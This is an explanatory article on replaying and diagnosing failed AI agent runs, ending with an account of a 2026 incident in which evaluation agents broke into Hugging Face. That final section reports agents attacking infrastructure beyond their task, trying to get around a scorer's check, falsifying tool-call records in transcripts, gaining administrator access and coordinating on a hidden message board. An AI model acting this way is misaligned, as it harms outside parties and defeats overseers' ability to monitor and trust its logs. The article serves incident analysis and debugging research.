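SymTrace compares the content of each request, but other systems compare printed results, the final state of a database, or only whether the task passed. The choice of what to compare can change the result considerably. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026), Liu and Lu examined this using old runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other apps that agents operate by writing code.

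Liu and Lu took all 71 failures from a collection of 147 runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model, twice under each of two settings, for 284 replays in all. One setting used the known configuration and set the random-number generator once. The other also reset the generator before every step. A run counted as matching under a setting only if both replays matched.

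| What had to match the original | Matching runs, generator set once | Matching runs, generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed results, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The first setting reproduced 59% of the runs by the strictest standard and, by the loosest, every run that finished. One run exceeded its resource limits, so its end state is unknown.

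Most of the mismatches in printed results were trivial. In 25 runs, the printed text differed because AppWorld's login credentials contain an expiry time that depends on random numbers. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code continue, 24 of these runs ended with the right database changes and verdict. Ignoring such differences is reasonable when the code stays the same, but it could be a mistake with a live agent, which might react to the changed text.

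In four other runs, by contrast, the printed results and verdicts matched but the databases didn't. The stored data really did differ, including users and text messages in the phone app. The verdicts didn't reflect this because the test checks whether the agent did its task, and the affected data wasn't part of that task.

Even a run that matches on all three counts can produce different results later. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run under both settings and found the same printed results, database contents and verdict. They then added the same request for a password-reset code to each. Both requests succeeded with the same message, but the two databases contained different codes because the random-number generators had been at different positions. The codes matched when Liu and Lu aligned the generators first.

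Two different reset codes can both be valid, but another addition to the same run changed what the agent's code could do. The added code logged out with the current credential and then tried to create a playlist with an earlier one. Under the first setting, the two credentials were different, so the earlier one still worked. Under the second, resetting the generator had made them identical, so logging out cancelled both and the app refused to create the playlist. Testing a repair also adds new steps to an old run, so the test could succeed or fail because of hidden state that the original comparison never covered.

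Checking a replay can create a false mismatch. When Liu and Lu exported the databases after AppWorld's grader had run instead of before, the number of matches under the second setting fell from 68 to 58. The grader had changed which database the export code read. Exporting from the original database restored all ten matches without changing the stored data.

The study covers one old version of AppWorld and one old model, and the examples with added steps come from a single run. A check of 12 runs from another benchmark found no differences. Liu and Lu didn't test whether imperfect replays lead engineers to choose worse repairs. Their results are a reason for anyone who claims to have reproduced a run to state exactly what matched. For the refund agent, matching the amount and the verdict might be enough to confirm what happened, but a test that continues from step 3 also needs the right order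 data, credentials and account state.

### Turning an incident into a test

After repairing a fault, engineers usually keep a test that fails if the fault returns. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that makes such tests from recorded agent runs. A developer marks each boundary in the agent's code, and Chronicle saves that boundary's input and output each time the agent reaches it. In a later test, the developer chooses which boundaries return their recorded output and which run again with the current code.

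A full replay, which returns the recorded output at every boundary, can't test a repair to a tool. Suppose the shop adds a limit to its refund tool and then replays the $7,315 run in full. The replay returns the recorded "refund accepted" without running the tool, so the result is the same whether or not the limit works. A full replay can still test the code between boundaries, such as the code that assembles the context.

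To test the limit, Chronicle returns the recorded reply for the first model call, which contains the faulty request, and runs the new version of the tool on that request. A check then confirms that the tool blocked the refund. The model's reply after the tool call must also be live, because the recorded one would tell the customer that the refund had gone through.

Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents that they built themselves. In one, an agent uses the order's identifier as the refund amount, much as the shop's agent did. In another, an agent misreads a request to sell about $1,000 of stock as an order to sell 1,000 shares and sells roughly $190,000 worth. The others involve a wrong currency, an email to too many people, a substituted bank account and a deleted production file. In all six, Chronicle's test failed with the original tool and passed with the repaired one. It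 also passed after harmless changes, such as new wording. A test that used only recorded results failed every time, even with the repaired tools.

The researchers then made 192 versions of the repaired tools, each with one small change, such as a different number or a reversed comparison. Chronicle's tests caught 51 of them, and the tests that used only recorded results caught none.

The tests caught a low share of the altered versions, but none of the 141 that passed allowed the recorded mistake to happen again. Of these, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and the other 31 still blocked the action but changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. The result does show that a test based on a single incident is narrow. If someone raised the shop's refund limit from $100 to $5,000, a test based on the $7,315 run would still pass.

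The benchmark used code that always gave the same reply in place of a real model, so the experiments show that Chronicle's mechanism works, but not that it can reproduce failures with a real model. Twenty full replays gave identical results, as expected from such code. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, and each agent had only three steps, with no loops or retries. With a real model, a live reply at the end of a test would cost money and could vary, but the shop could avoid this by ending the test once the tool had accepted or refused the payment.

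Chronicle's matching is looser than SymTrace's. It checks that the agent reaches each named boundary as many times as before, but not that it reaches different boundaries in the same order. It also can't detect a boundary that the developer forgot to mark, so an unmarked call to a clock or database would run live and could make the test unreliable.

How much a test can establish depends on whether the repair works through the model. For the refund, the possibilities are:

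| Repair | What must run live | What one run can establish | What requires repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block refunds above the order total | The refund tool | Whether the tool refuses the recorded request | Nothing, for this request |
| Correct the label in the lookup tool | The lookup tool, then the model | Whether the tool now returns the right label | How often the model then requests $40 |
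| Stop the harness from dropping the price | The harness, then the model | Whether the price reaches the context | How often the model then requests $40 |
| Reword the instructions or change the model | The model | Very little | How often the new version requests the wrong amount |

The shop also needs tests in which the tool should pay the refund, because a tool that refused every request would pass any test made from the $7,315 run. The shop could catch this mistake by recording an ordinary $40 refund and checking that the repaired tool still pays it.

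## Finding the step that caused a failure

A test can show that a repair works, but engineers first have to find the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. It is manageable in a run of five steps, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes runs of 50 to 200 steps, in which a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have come to depend on it. An investigator can read the trace, or change a step, run the rest again and see whether the failure disappears.

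### Where the harm appears and where it began

At step 3 the model decided on a refund of $7,315, and step 4 executed the payment, but the harm doesn't appear until the accountant closes the month.

An agent may act on a mistake many steps after making it. Suppose a purchasing agent notes at step 7 that a supplier's prices are in dollars, when they are in yen, and places an order at step 50. Every calculation in between repeats the mistake from step 7. *FALAT* (2026) calls such steps carriers and describes a way to distinguish them from the step that introduced the error. The method follows the dependencies between steps, discards any step whose effects can't reach the final output, and assesses for each remaining step whether correcting it would have produced the right outcome.

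Most of this research looks for the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. Because this definition covers only the agent's actions, the step it identifies may not be where the repair is needed. If the lookup tool had mislabelled the order number as the total, the decisive error would still be at step 3, since requesting $40 there would have produced the right refund, but the shop would need to repair the tool.

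### Reading the trace

The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, made failure attribution measurable. It contains logs of failed runs by groups of agents, with the agent and step responsible for each failure labeled by people. A language model reads a log and predicts both. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicts the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the predicted step belongs to the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may act many times in a run.

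In the benchmark's first tests, models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. According to Shah, the best accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure was about 14%. That figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Part of the early difficulty came from how researchers prompted the models. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in each log and added a short reminder of the guidance the human annotators had followed. On one part of the benchmark, these two changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24%.

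With later methods, reading a trace works much better than the 14% figure suggests, although it still fails about half the time or more. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025, last revised January 2026) reports a step accuracy of 51.6% using Claude Sonnet 4 on runs by agent systems that an algorithm assembled. On runs by systems that people designed, the accuracy was 27.6%. The influence graphs described earlier reached 55.2% on part of the same benchmark. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because the methods use different models and some of them receive the correct answer to the agent's task.

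Several newer methods give the model less to read or more structure to work with. Huo and colleagues' AgentRx has a language model write rules that a correct run should satisfy, then checks each step against them and passes the violations to a judge model. Another method hides the repetitive parts of a coding agent's log and lets the investigating model retrieve them when needed.

Other researchers train models for the task, which requires many failures with known causes. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a system that produces these automatically by replacing an agent's actions with correct ones to find the step that decides the outcome, and by planting faults in runs. The system produced more than 2,000 labelled failures. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained on them outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

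Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that the activations a language model produces while reading a failed run only weakly separate the step that caused the failure from the others. They therefore train a second program to transform the activations into a form that separates the steps better.

### Disagreement about the right answer

Accuracy is calculated as if each failure had one correct label. According to Ma and colleagues, Who&When's annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases and at first disagreed about roughly 20%. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, which produces a single label but doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity.

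Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases themselves and judged the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In one run, they first scrolled through a website to find a page and later tried its calendar. The two attempts failed for different reasons, so it makes little sense to look for one step that caused the failure. In five cases, two agents shared the blame. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven cases, they could find no clear error at the labelled step.

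| Model | Step accuracy, 14 uncertain cases | Step accuracy, 15 other cases | All 29 cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% | 31% |

GPT-5 did better where the labels were clear, but GPT-4o did slightly better overall. With so few cases, neither difference is reliable. Ma and colleagues may also have been more likely to question labels that the models had missed, which would exaggerate the gap between the two groups. Even so, a benchmark whose labels are this uncertain can't rank good methods precisely.

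*Who&amp;When Pro* avoids the problem by creating the failures. Its system replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injects an error, so the researchers know where the failure began. The collection contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. The labels for the failing step are far more certain, but a method that finds injected errors may do worse on an agent's own mistakes.

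### Explanations for people

Knowing which step caused a failure isn't much use without an explanation of what went wrong there. *BenchTrace* (2026) examines whether agents that reflect on a past failure avoid it later. Agents that recognised the failure, found the step and diagnosed the error correctly did significantly better. Finding the right step but misdiagnosing the error was associated with worse results, perhaps because the agent acted on a misleading explanation.

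*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested explanations of failures on ten software developers with up to five years' experience and ten people from product management, design and data annotation. Joshi's system uses GPT-4 models to turn a coding agent's trace into a report with a diagram of the run, an explanation of the root cause and suggested fixes. The 32 failures came from 87 runs on short programming problems.

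Each participant investigated three failures: one with only the raw trace, one with the trace and an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one with Joshi's report.

| Group and measure | Raw trace | Trace and general-purpose model | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, minutes to understand the failure | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Developers, accuracy on the root cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
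| Others, minutes to understand the failure | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Others, accuracy on the root cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |

Developers were 2.8 times as fast with the report as with the raw trace, and their accuracy was 47 percentage points higher. Explanations from a general-purpose model produced more than half of each improvement, so much of the gain came from having any explanation at all.

The study is small, and Joshi designed the system being tested. Each participant saw a different failure in each form, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the failures were. Joshi also claims that participants were 73% more accurate at proposing fixes, but that figure doesn't follow from the reported scores.

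A more important concern is that a clear but wrong report could lead people to the wrong repair faster. The system put 26 of the 32 failures in the right category and misclassified the other six. Participants were much more confident with the report than with the raw trace, but the results don't separate the cases in which its diagnosis was wrong.

### Intervening on a step

Reading the trace can suggest that a different request at step 3 would have prevented the loss, but the trace records only what happened. Testing that explanation requires running the agent again from the changed step. Editing the recorded text isn't enough because, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out, an edited trace can't show whether the agent would have passed a fault on or recovered from it.

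Shah's Causal Agent Replay does this systematically. It treats a run as a structural causal model, a description of which quantities determine which others. Given such a model, an investigator can set one quantity by hand and observe the consequences. Shah writes a run of n steps as

τ = [s(0), (a(1), o(1)), (a(2), o(2)), …, (a(n), o(n)), y]

Here s(0) is the starting state, and s(k) is everything the agent bases its decision on at step k. The agent's action a(k) is a random draw from the actions the model might take in that state, and o(k) is the result the tool returns. A function supplied by the developer calculates the outcome y, a score between 0 and 1. For the refund, that function could compare the payment with the order total.

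After replay has rebuilt the state before step k, an investigator can apply one of five operations:

| Operation | What it does at step k | Possible use for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | Lets the same model choose again | See how often it requests $7,315 |
| `do_action` | Forces a particular action | Request $40 and check the rest of the run |
| `do_observation` | Replaces a tool's result | Correct a wrong label in the order record |
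| `do_context` | Edits the message history | Restore a price that the harness dropped |
| `do_policy` | Switches to another model from this step on | See whether a different model makes the same mistake |

Resampling is the basis of Shah's method for assigning blame. The system keeps all steps before k as they were, lets the model choose again at step k, and runs the agent to the end. It repeats this K times. Since the original run failed, the effect of the step is

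effect(k) = 1 − (share of the K reruns that fail)

Suppose the shop resamples step 3 of the refund run 20 times and four reruns pay the wrong amount. The failure rate is 20%, so the effect is 80 percentage points. But with only 20 reruns, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Causal Agent Replay reports this kind of range with every effect.

Resampling can reveal an unlucky choice, but it may miss a fault in the information the model received. If the order record contained "total: 7315", the model would probably request that amount every time. Nearly every rerun would fail, whichever step it started from, so no step would appear to have an effect. This result suggests that the model's input was faulty, and an engineer can test this by correcting a tool result or the context and rerunning the agent.

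### Why an irrelevant step can seem to matter

Suppose instead that the model received the right information but requests the wrong amount in 20% of attempts. Resampling would then give these results:

| Step resampled | Steps that run again | Reruns that fail | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request the order lookup | 1 to 5 | 20% | 80 points |
| 3. Request the refund | 3 to 5 | 20% | 80 points |
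| 5. Write the confirmation | 5 | 100% | 0 points |

Step 1 was fine, but it appears to matter because restarting there also gives the model another attempt at step 3. Restarting from any step before step 3 would have the same effect, so the size of the effect alone can't identify the decision that went wrong.

Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, given the uncertainty of the estimate. In this example, that is step 3. A new choice there can still save the run, but by step 5 the money has gone.

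The rule identifies the last chance to avoid a failure, which isn't always where the error began. Suppose the purchasing agent that confused yen with dollars at step 7 reviews its order at step 49, and the review would catch the mistake half the time. Resampling step 49 would make half the reruns succeed, so the rule would select the review. The decisive error would be at step 7 under Who&When's definition. Developers might want to repair both steps, but they would need to know whether the method had found the original error or the last chance to catch it.

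The selected step can also depend on the number of reruns. If a late step would save the run only 5% of the time, 20 reruns have about a 36% chance of showing no effect. More reruns might detect the effect and move the point of commitment to that step.

### When two steps must both fail

Some failures happen only when two mistakes are made. Suppose the shop adds a second model that reviews each refund, and $7,315 goes out only if the agent requests it and the reviewer approves it. In the original run, the agent mistakenly requested the refund and the reviewer mistakenly approved it. If either chooses again, it has a 30% chance of repeating its mistake.

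An investigator might keep the wrong request fixed and resample only the review. The failure rate would fall from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. Resampling only the request, with the wrong approval fixed, would also have an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.40, but resampling both steps would lower the failure rate to 0.3² = 0.09, an effect of only 0.91. The single-step tests count much of the same effect twice because correcting either mistake prevents the failure. If a resampled step never repeated its mistake, each step would have an effect of 1 and the sum would be 2.

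Testing each step while the other varies creates the opposite problem. Keeping the wrong request while the reviewer's response varies raises the failure rate only from 9% to 30%, because the reviewer usually catches the error. If the reviewer almost never missed it, the request would appear to have almost no effect.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, combines both comparisons. It starts with every step free to vary and fixes the original actions one at a time. Each step gets credit for the increase in the failure rate when its action becomes fixed, averaged over every possible order:

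| Order of fixing the original actions | Credit to the request | Credit to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Request, then review | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Review, then request | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The two steps now share the blame equally, and their values add up to the correct total of 0.91.

Shah tested this on a synthetic model in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both failed, and a third step made no difference. Causal Agent Replay estimated the values from a random sample of orders. It gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step about zero. The total was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91. In another synthetic model, where one of three steps was pivotal, the point-of-commitment rule selected that step.

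These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known and simple, but not that the method finds the causes of failures in working agents. Shapley values may also be harder to interpret in a real run, because computing them can require holding a later action fixed while changing an earlier one. For example, on a rerun, the refund agent might ask the customer to confirm the order number. Forcing it to issue the original refund immediately afterwards would create a run that the agent would never have produced.

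### Tests on working agents

DoVer combines reading a failed run with intervening in it. A language model divides the run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and proposes a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent at that step, and the agents continue from there three times. If at least two reruns succeed, Ma and colleagues count the hypothesis that the step was faulty as validated. They count it as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two reruns but made little progress. If the agents didn't follow the instruction, the result is usually inconclusive.

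| Source of the tasks | Interventions | Successful reruns | Hypotheses validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |

The remaining hypotheses were partially validated, meaning the agents made progress but usually didn't finish the task. On mathematics problems with another agent framework, 49% of reruns succeeded. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures for these experiments because the published logs contained only the agents' messages, which weren't enough to replay the runs.

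One hypothesis was refuted on a question about a train timetable. The model's hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. Rerunning the agent with an instruction to open the file changed nothing, which showed that the diagnosis was wrong. A person who only read the diagnosis might have accepted it.

A successful rerun is weaker evidence. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise the agents' work after the final answer, but not with unedited reruns from the same step, so some of the successes could be luck. If unedited reruns succeeded 20% of the time, about 10% of hypotheses whose edits made no difference would still pass the two-out-of-three test. Liu and Lu explain that *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses this by comparing each changed action with a placebo, a rerun that repeats the original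 action. *VERSE* (2026) counts a repair only if it also succeeds in a second replay.

A repair that works reliably may not identify the cause. Telling the refund agent at step 3 that "the order total is $40" would probably produce the right refund whether the tool had mislabelled the number, the harness had dropped the price or the model had confused the two figures. An intervention can distinguish these causes only if it works under one explanation and fails under another. *ReplayRCA* therefore credits a diagnosis for leading to an effective intervention, and doesn't claim that the chosen step was the earliest cause.

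*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a suspicious step, applies a correction designed for that diagnosis and replays the run. If the replay succeeds, it uses the contrast between the two runs to revise its conclusion about where the error occurred. REFLECT measures whether the final diagnosis names the right step, while DoVer mainly measures whether an intervention repairs the run.

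On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same auditing model. Its advantage was largest for runs with structured tool calls, such as those of the refund agent. Lin and colleagues also report that it gives useful locations when the correct answer to the task isn't available, as is usually the case in a live service. These results don't show whether REFLECT or DoVer would be better for a developer, because the two systems measure success differently. REFLECT's scores depend on the benchmarks' labels being right. DoVer avoids that dependence, but it can count an edit as a success when the edit merely works around the fault.

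*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes on individual steps, then looks for the smallest change that repairs the run. The paper reports validated repairs on four benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, question answering and medical web searches. CausalFlow's repairs were consistently more localised than those made by rule-of-thumb refinement, and it did better on complex retrieval tasks.

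### Cost, side effects and faults outside any step

Testing every step takes a lot of computation. For a run of 50 steps, 20 resamples at each step require 1,000 partial reruns, which contain about 25,500 steps, as many as 510 complete runs. Exact Shapley values would require the failure rate for every combination of fixed and free steps, about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. Causal Agent Replay therefore limits how much it samples, which makes its results less precise. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a method for auditing groups of agents, reports that the computation for its exact results doubles with each additional candidate. The practical limit is about eight candidates if the calculation has to finish within a second.

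DoVer and REFLECT reduce the number of tests needed by having a model read the trace and choose a few steps to test. Testing can rule out a step that the model chose wrongly, but it can't find the cause if the model didn't choose that step.

Shah's method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, and its demonstrations use simulated tools. A simulation must handle requests that the original agent never made. For example, if a resampled refund agent asks for the customer's payment history and the original agent didn't, a recording of the original run contains no reply. An unrealistic reply could change the outcome and make the resampled step look responsible.

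Errors in the outcome score can also make the point-of-commitment rule select the wrong step. Suppose a language model judges the reruns and mistakes a bad refund for a good one 5% of the time. If the shop resamples the confirmation message 100 times, about five reruns will appear to succeed, although the refund had already gone out. With that many reruns, the false effect may be distinguishable from zero, and the rule would then select the confirmation as the point of commitment. Shah recommends scoring outcomes with fixed rules where possible, such as checking whether the refund exceeds the order total.

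Some failures have no stable location in the run. *Before the Fall* describes a search for the shortest opening part of a run after which the failure recurs. The tests used small open-weight models on calendar, refund, email and inventory tasks. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had an opening part that ended partway through the run, and seven gave unstable results. In the other five, this part had no steps, because the agent tended to fail from the beginning. The task, the instructions or the model itself may have caused those five failures.

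An agent's design can also make failure likely even when no single step is wrong. In Joshi's experiment, 18 of the 32 failures occurred because the agent reached its limit on attempts without making progress, and Joshi had set that limit as low as one in some runs. Many of DoVer's inconclusive results had a similar cause. For example, the coordinating agent could tell the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool to do this. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer repaired three runs that had been inconclusive.

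The shop's missing refund limit is another fault of this kind. The payment service accepted $7,315 because nothing in the design prevented it, and an engineer can't test the effect of a missing limit by resampling a step. To measure how much its absence contributed to the failure, the shop would have to add the limit and compare complete runs with and without it.

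## What investigators could establish about incidents in 2026

In most attribution experiments, researchers choose or plant the failures. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 were a harder test, because investigators started without knowing what had happened or which records would matter. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a practice program through one specified flaw, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

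OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could redact non-public information from their report. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation, so the evidence on monitoring comes mainly from OpenAI.

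### Alerts before and after the breach

OpenAI's monitoring raised several alerts, but none of those in its report concerned the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
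| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server. Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's report describes no alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked whether the incident had affected its own data |
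| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In June, the responders knew about the messages but let the evaluation continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognise the importance of the messages in early July either. A more sensitive detector would not have corrected that judgement.

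The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI connected it to the incident at Hugging Face only because both companies had records of the same credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's server and an outside account the agents had used for storage. Without these matches, OpenAI might have treated the two incidents as unrelated for longer.

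OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning. It claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI designed the expansion after it knew what had happened. Its report gives no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many other alerts the team would have received that day.

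### Records that survived

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on the internal server. OpenAI copied the contents of this message board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues reassembled 1.2 million entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the entries were fragments of files that the agents had split up to share. The messages survived because the server kept what the agents wrote to it, although nobody had designed the board as a log.

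The second main source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning text. Many were millions of tokens long. OpenAI first supplied only about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack.

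OpenAI then supplied a larger set of transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for the board's location. This time, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent but not a particular action. They estimate that the final set covers slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. They could run this test because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately. With only the transcripts, they would have had no comparable way to detect that the earlier set lacked most of the relevant ones.

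Even the larger set of transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and others had lost a section when the agent's container (its isolated working environment) reset to an earlier state. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by checking the date on its computer. They tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

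Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they could not establish why. A record of how each run ended might have settled the question.

At least 96 transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that better falsifications would have been harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings could be right if the graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts OpenAI supplied, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

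The agents had also gained administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones. They consider significant changes to the board unlikely but could not rule them out.

### Reading a thousand transcripts

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, for most of the analysis. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 in computing credits that the work used. The model searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, including attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents and trying to deceive people. For each relevant passage, it wrote an explanation and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a random sample, then summarised them for the investigators.

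In one of these searches, investigators found that about 700 agents joined the attack. In another, they checked whether any agent had considered warning a human, a question few people would have planned for when they set up the logs. They found between three and six genuine cases, and in none of them did the agent follow through. They could look for thoughts that had led to no action because the transcripts included full reasoning text.

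The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One omitted a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages.

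GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it was helping to analyze, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Repeating the searches with an unrelated model would have provided a partial check.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The first explanation was that the agents were looking for answers to their test. Fortune (2026) gave this explanation in July, based on Hugging Face's investigation, and OpenAI's August report also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that most agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work.

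The agents' actions fit both explanations, since an agent might download a private dataset for either purpose. What they had written beforehand distinguishes the two. They had already worked out how to produce answers that the scorer would accept, but had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that it would also check how they obtained them. Much of their work before the attack went into getting around this check. OpenAI had not included one, so a record of how the scorer worked would not have explained the agents' behaviour without a record of what they had inferred about it.

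Wijk and colleagues measured the motives by having an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis agent could assign several motives to each.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
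| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two motives are almost equally common, so these counts alone don't favour either explanation. When the analysis agent had to pick a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. The agents' earlier work supports this conclusion, but the 60% figure is weak evidence by itself.

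All of this evidence is stated reasoning and has the weaknesses described earlier, although the investigators had the full text. In many cases, the text also shows that agents recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

OpenAI looked for causes outside the individual transcripts. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This supports the view that impossible tasks led agents to cheat. But agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board, and an agent is likely to spend longer on a task it can't solve, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long run.

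OpenAI also searched the reasoning from earlier training. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often and sometimes received a reward for it. The transcripts from July could not have shown this. The finding makes training a likely contributor, but a rising trend in one run doesn't show how much of the later behaviour training caused.

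### What nobody reran

Neither report describes a replay of the agents' own runs. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and withdrew from research after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not query the model to test their explanations. For example, they could not tell an agent that the scorer ignored its methods and see whether it still joined the attack.

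Replaying the incident would have been difficult even with access to the model. Each agent's context depended on messages from hundreds of others, and the transcripts lacked the exact times needed to put parallel actions in order. Rerunning any step live would also have required a safe copy of Hugging Face's systems as they were in July. Engineers could more easily have replayed one agent up to the moment it found the board, then changed what it read there. That might have shown how much the messages influenced that agent, but not how the whole group would have behaved.

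In a new evaluation, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from Codex. OpenAI doesn't name the model and didn't test the harness and prompt separately, so the result doesn't show which of them helped or whether they would have stopped the agents in July.

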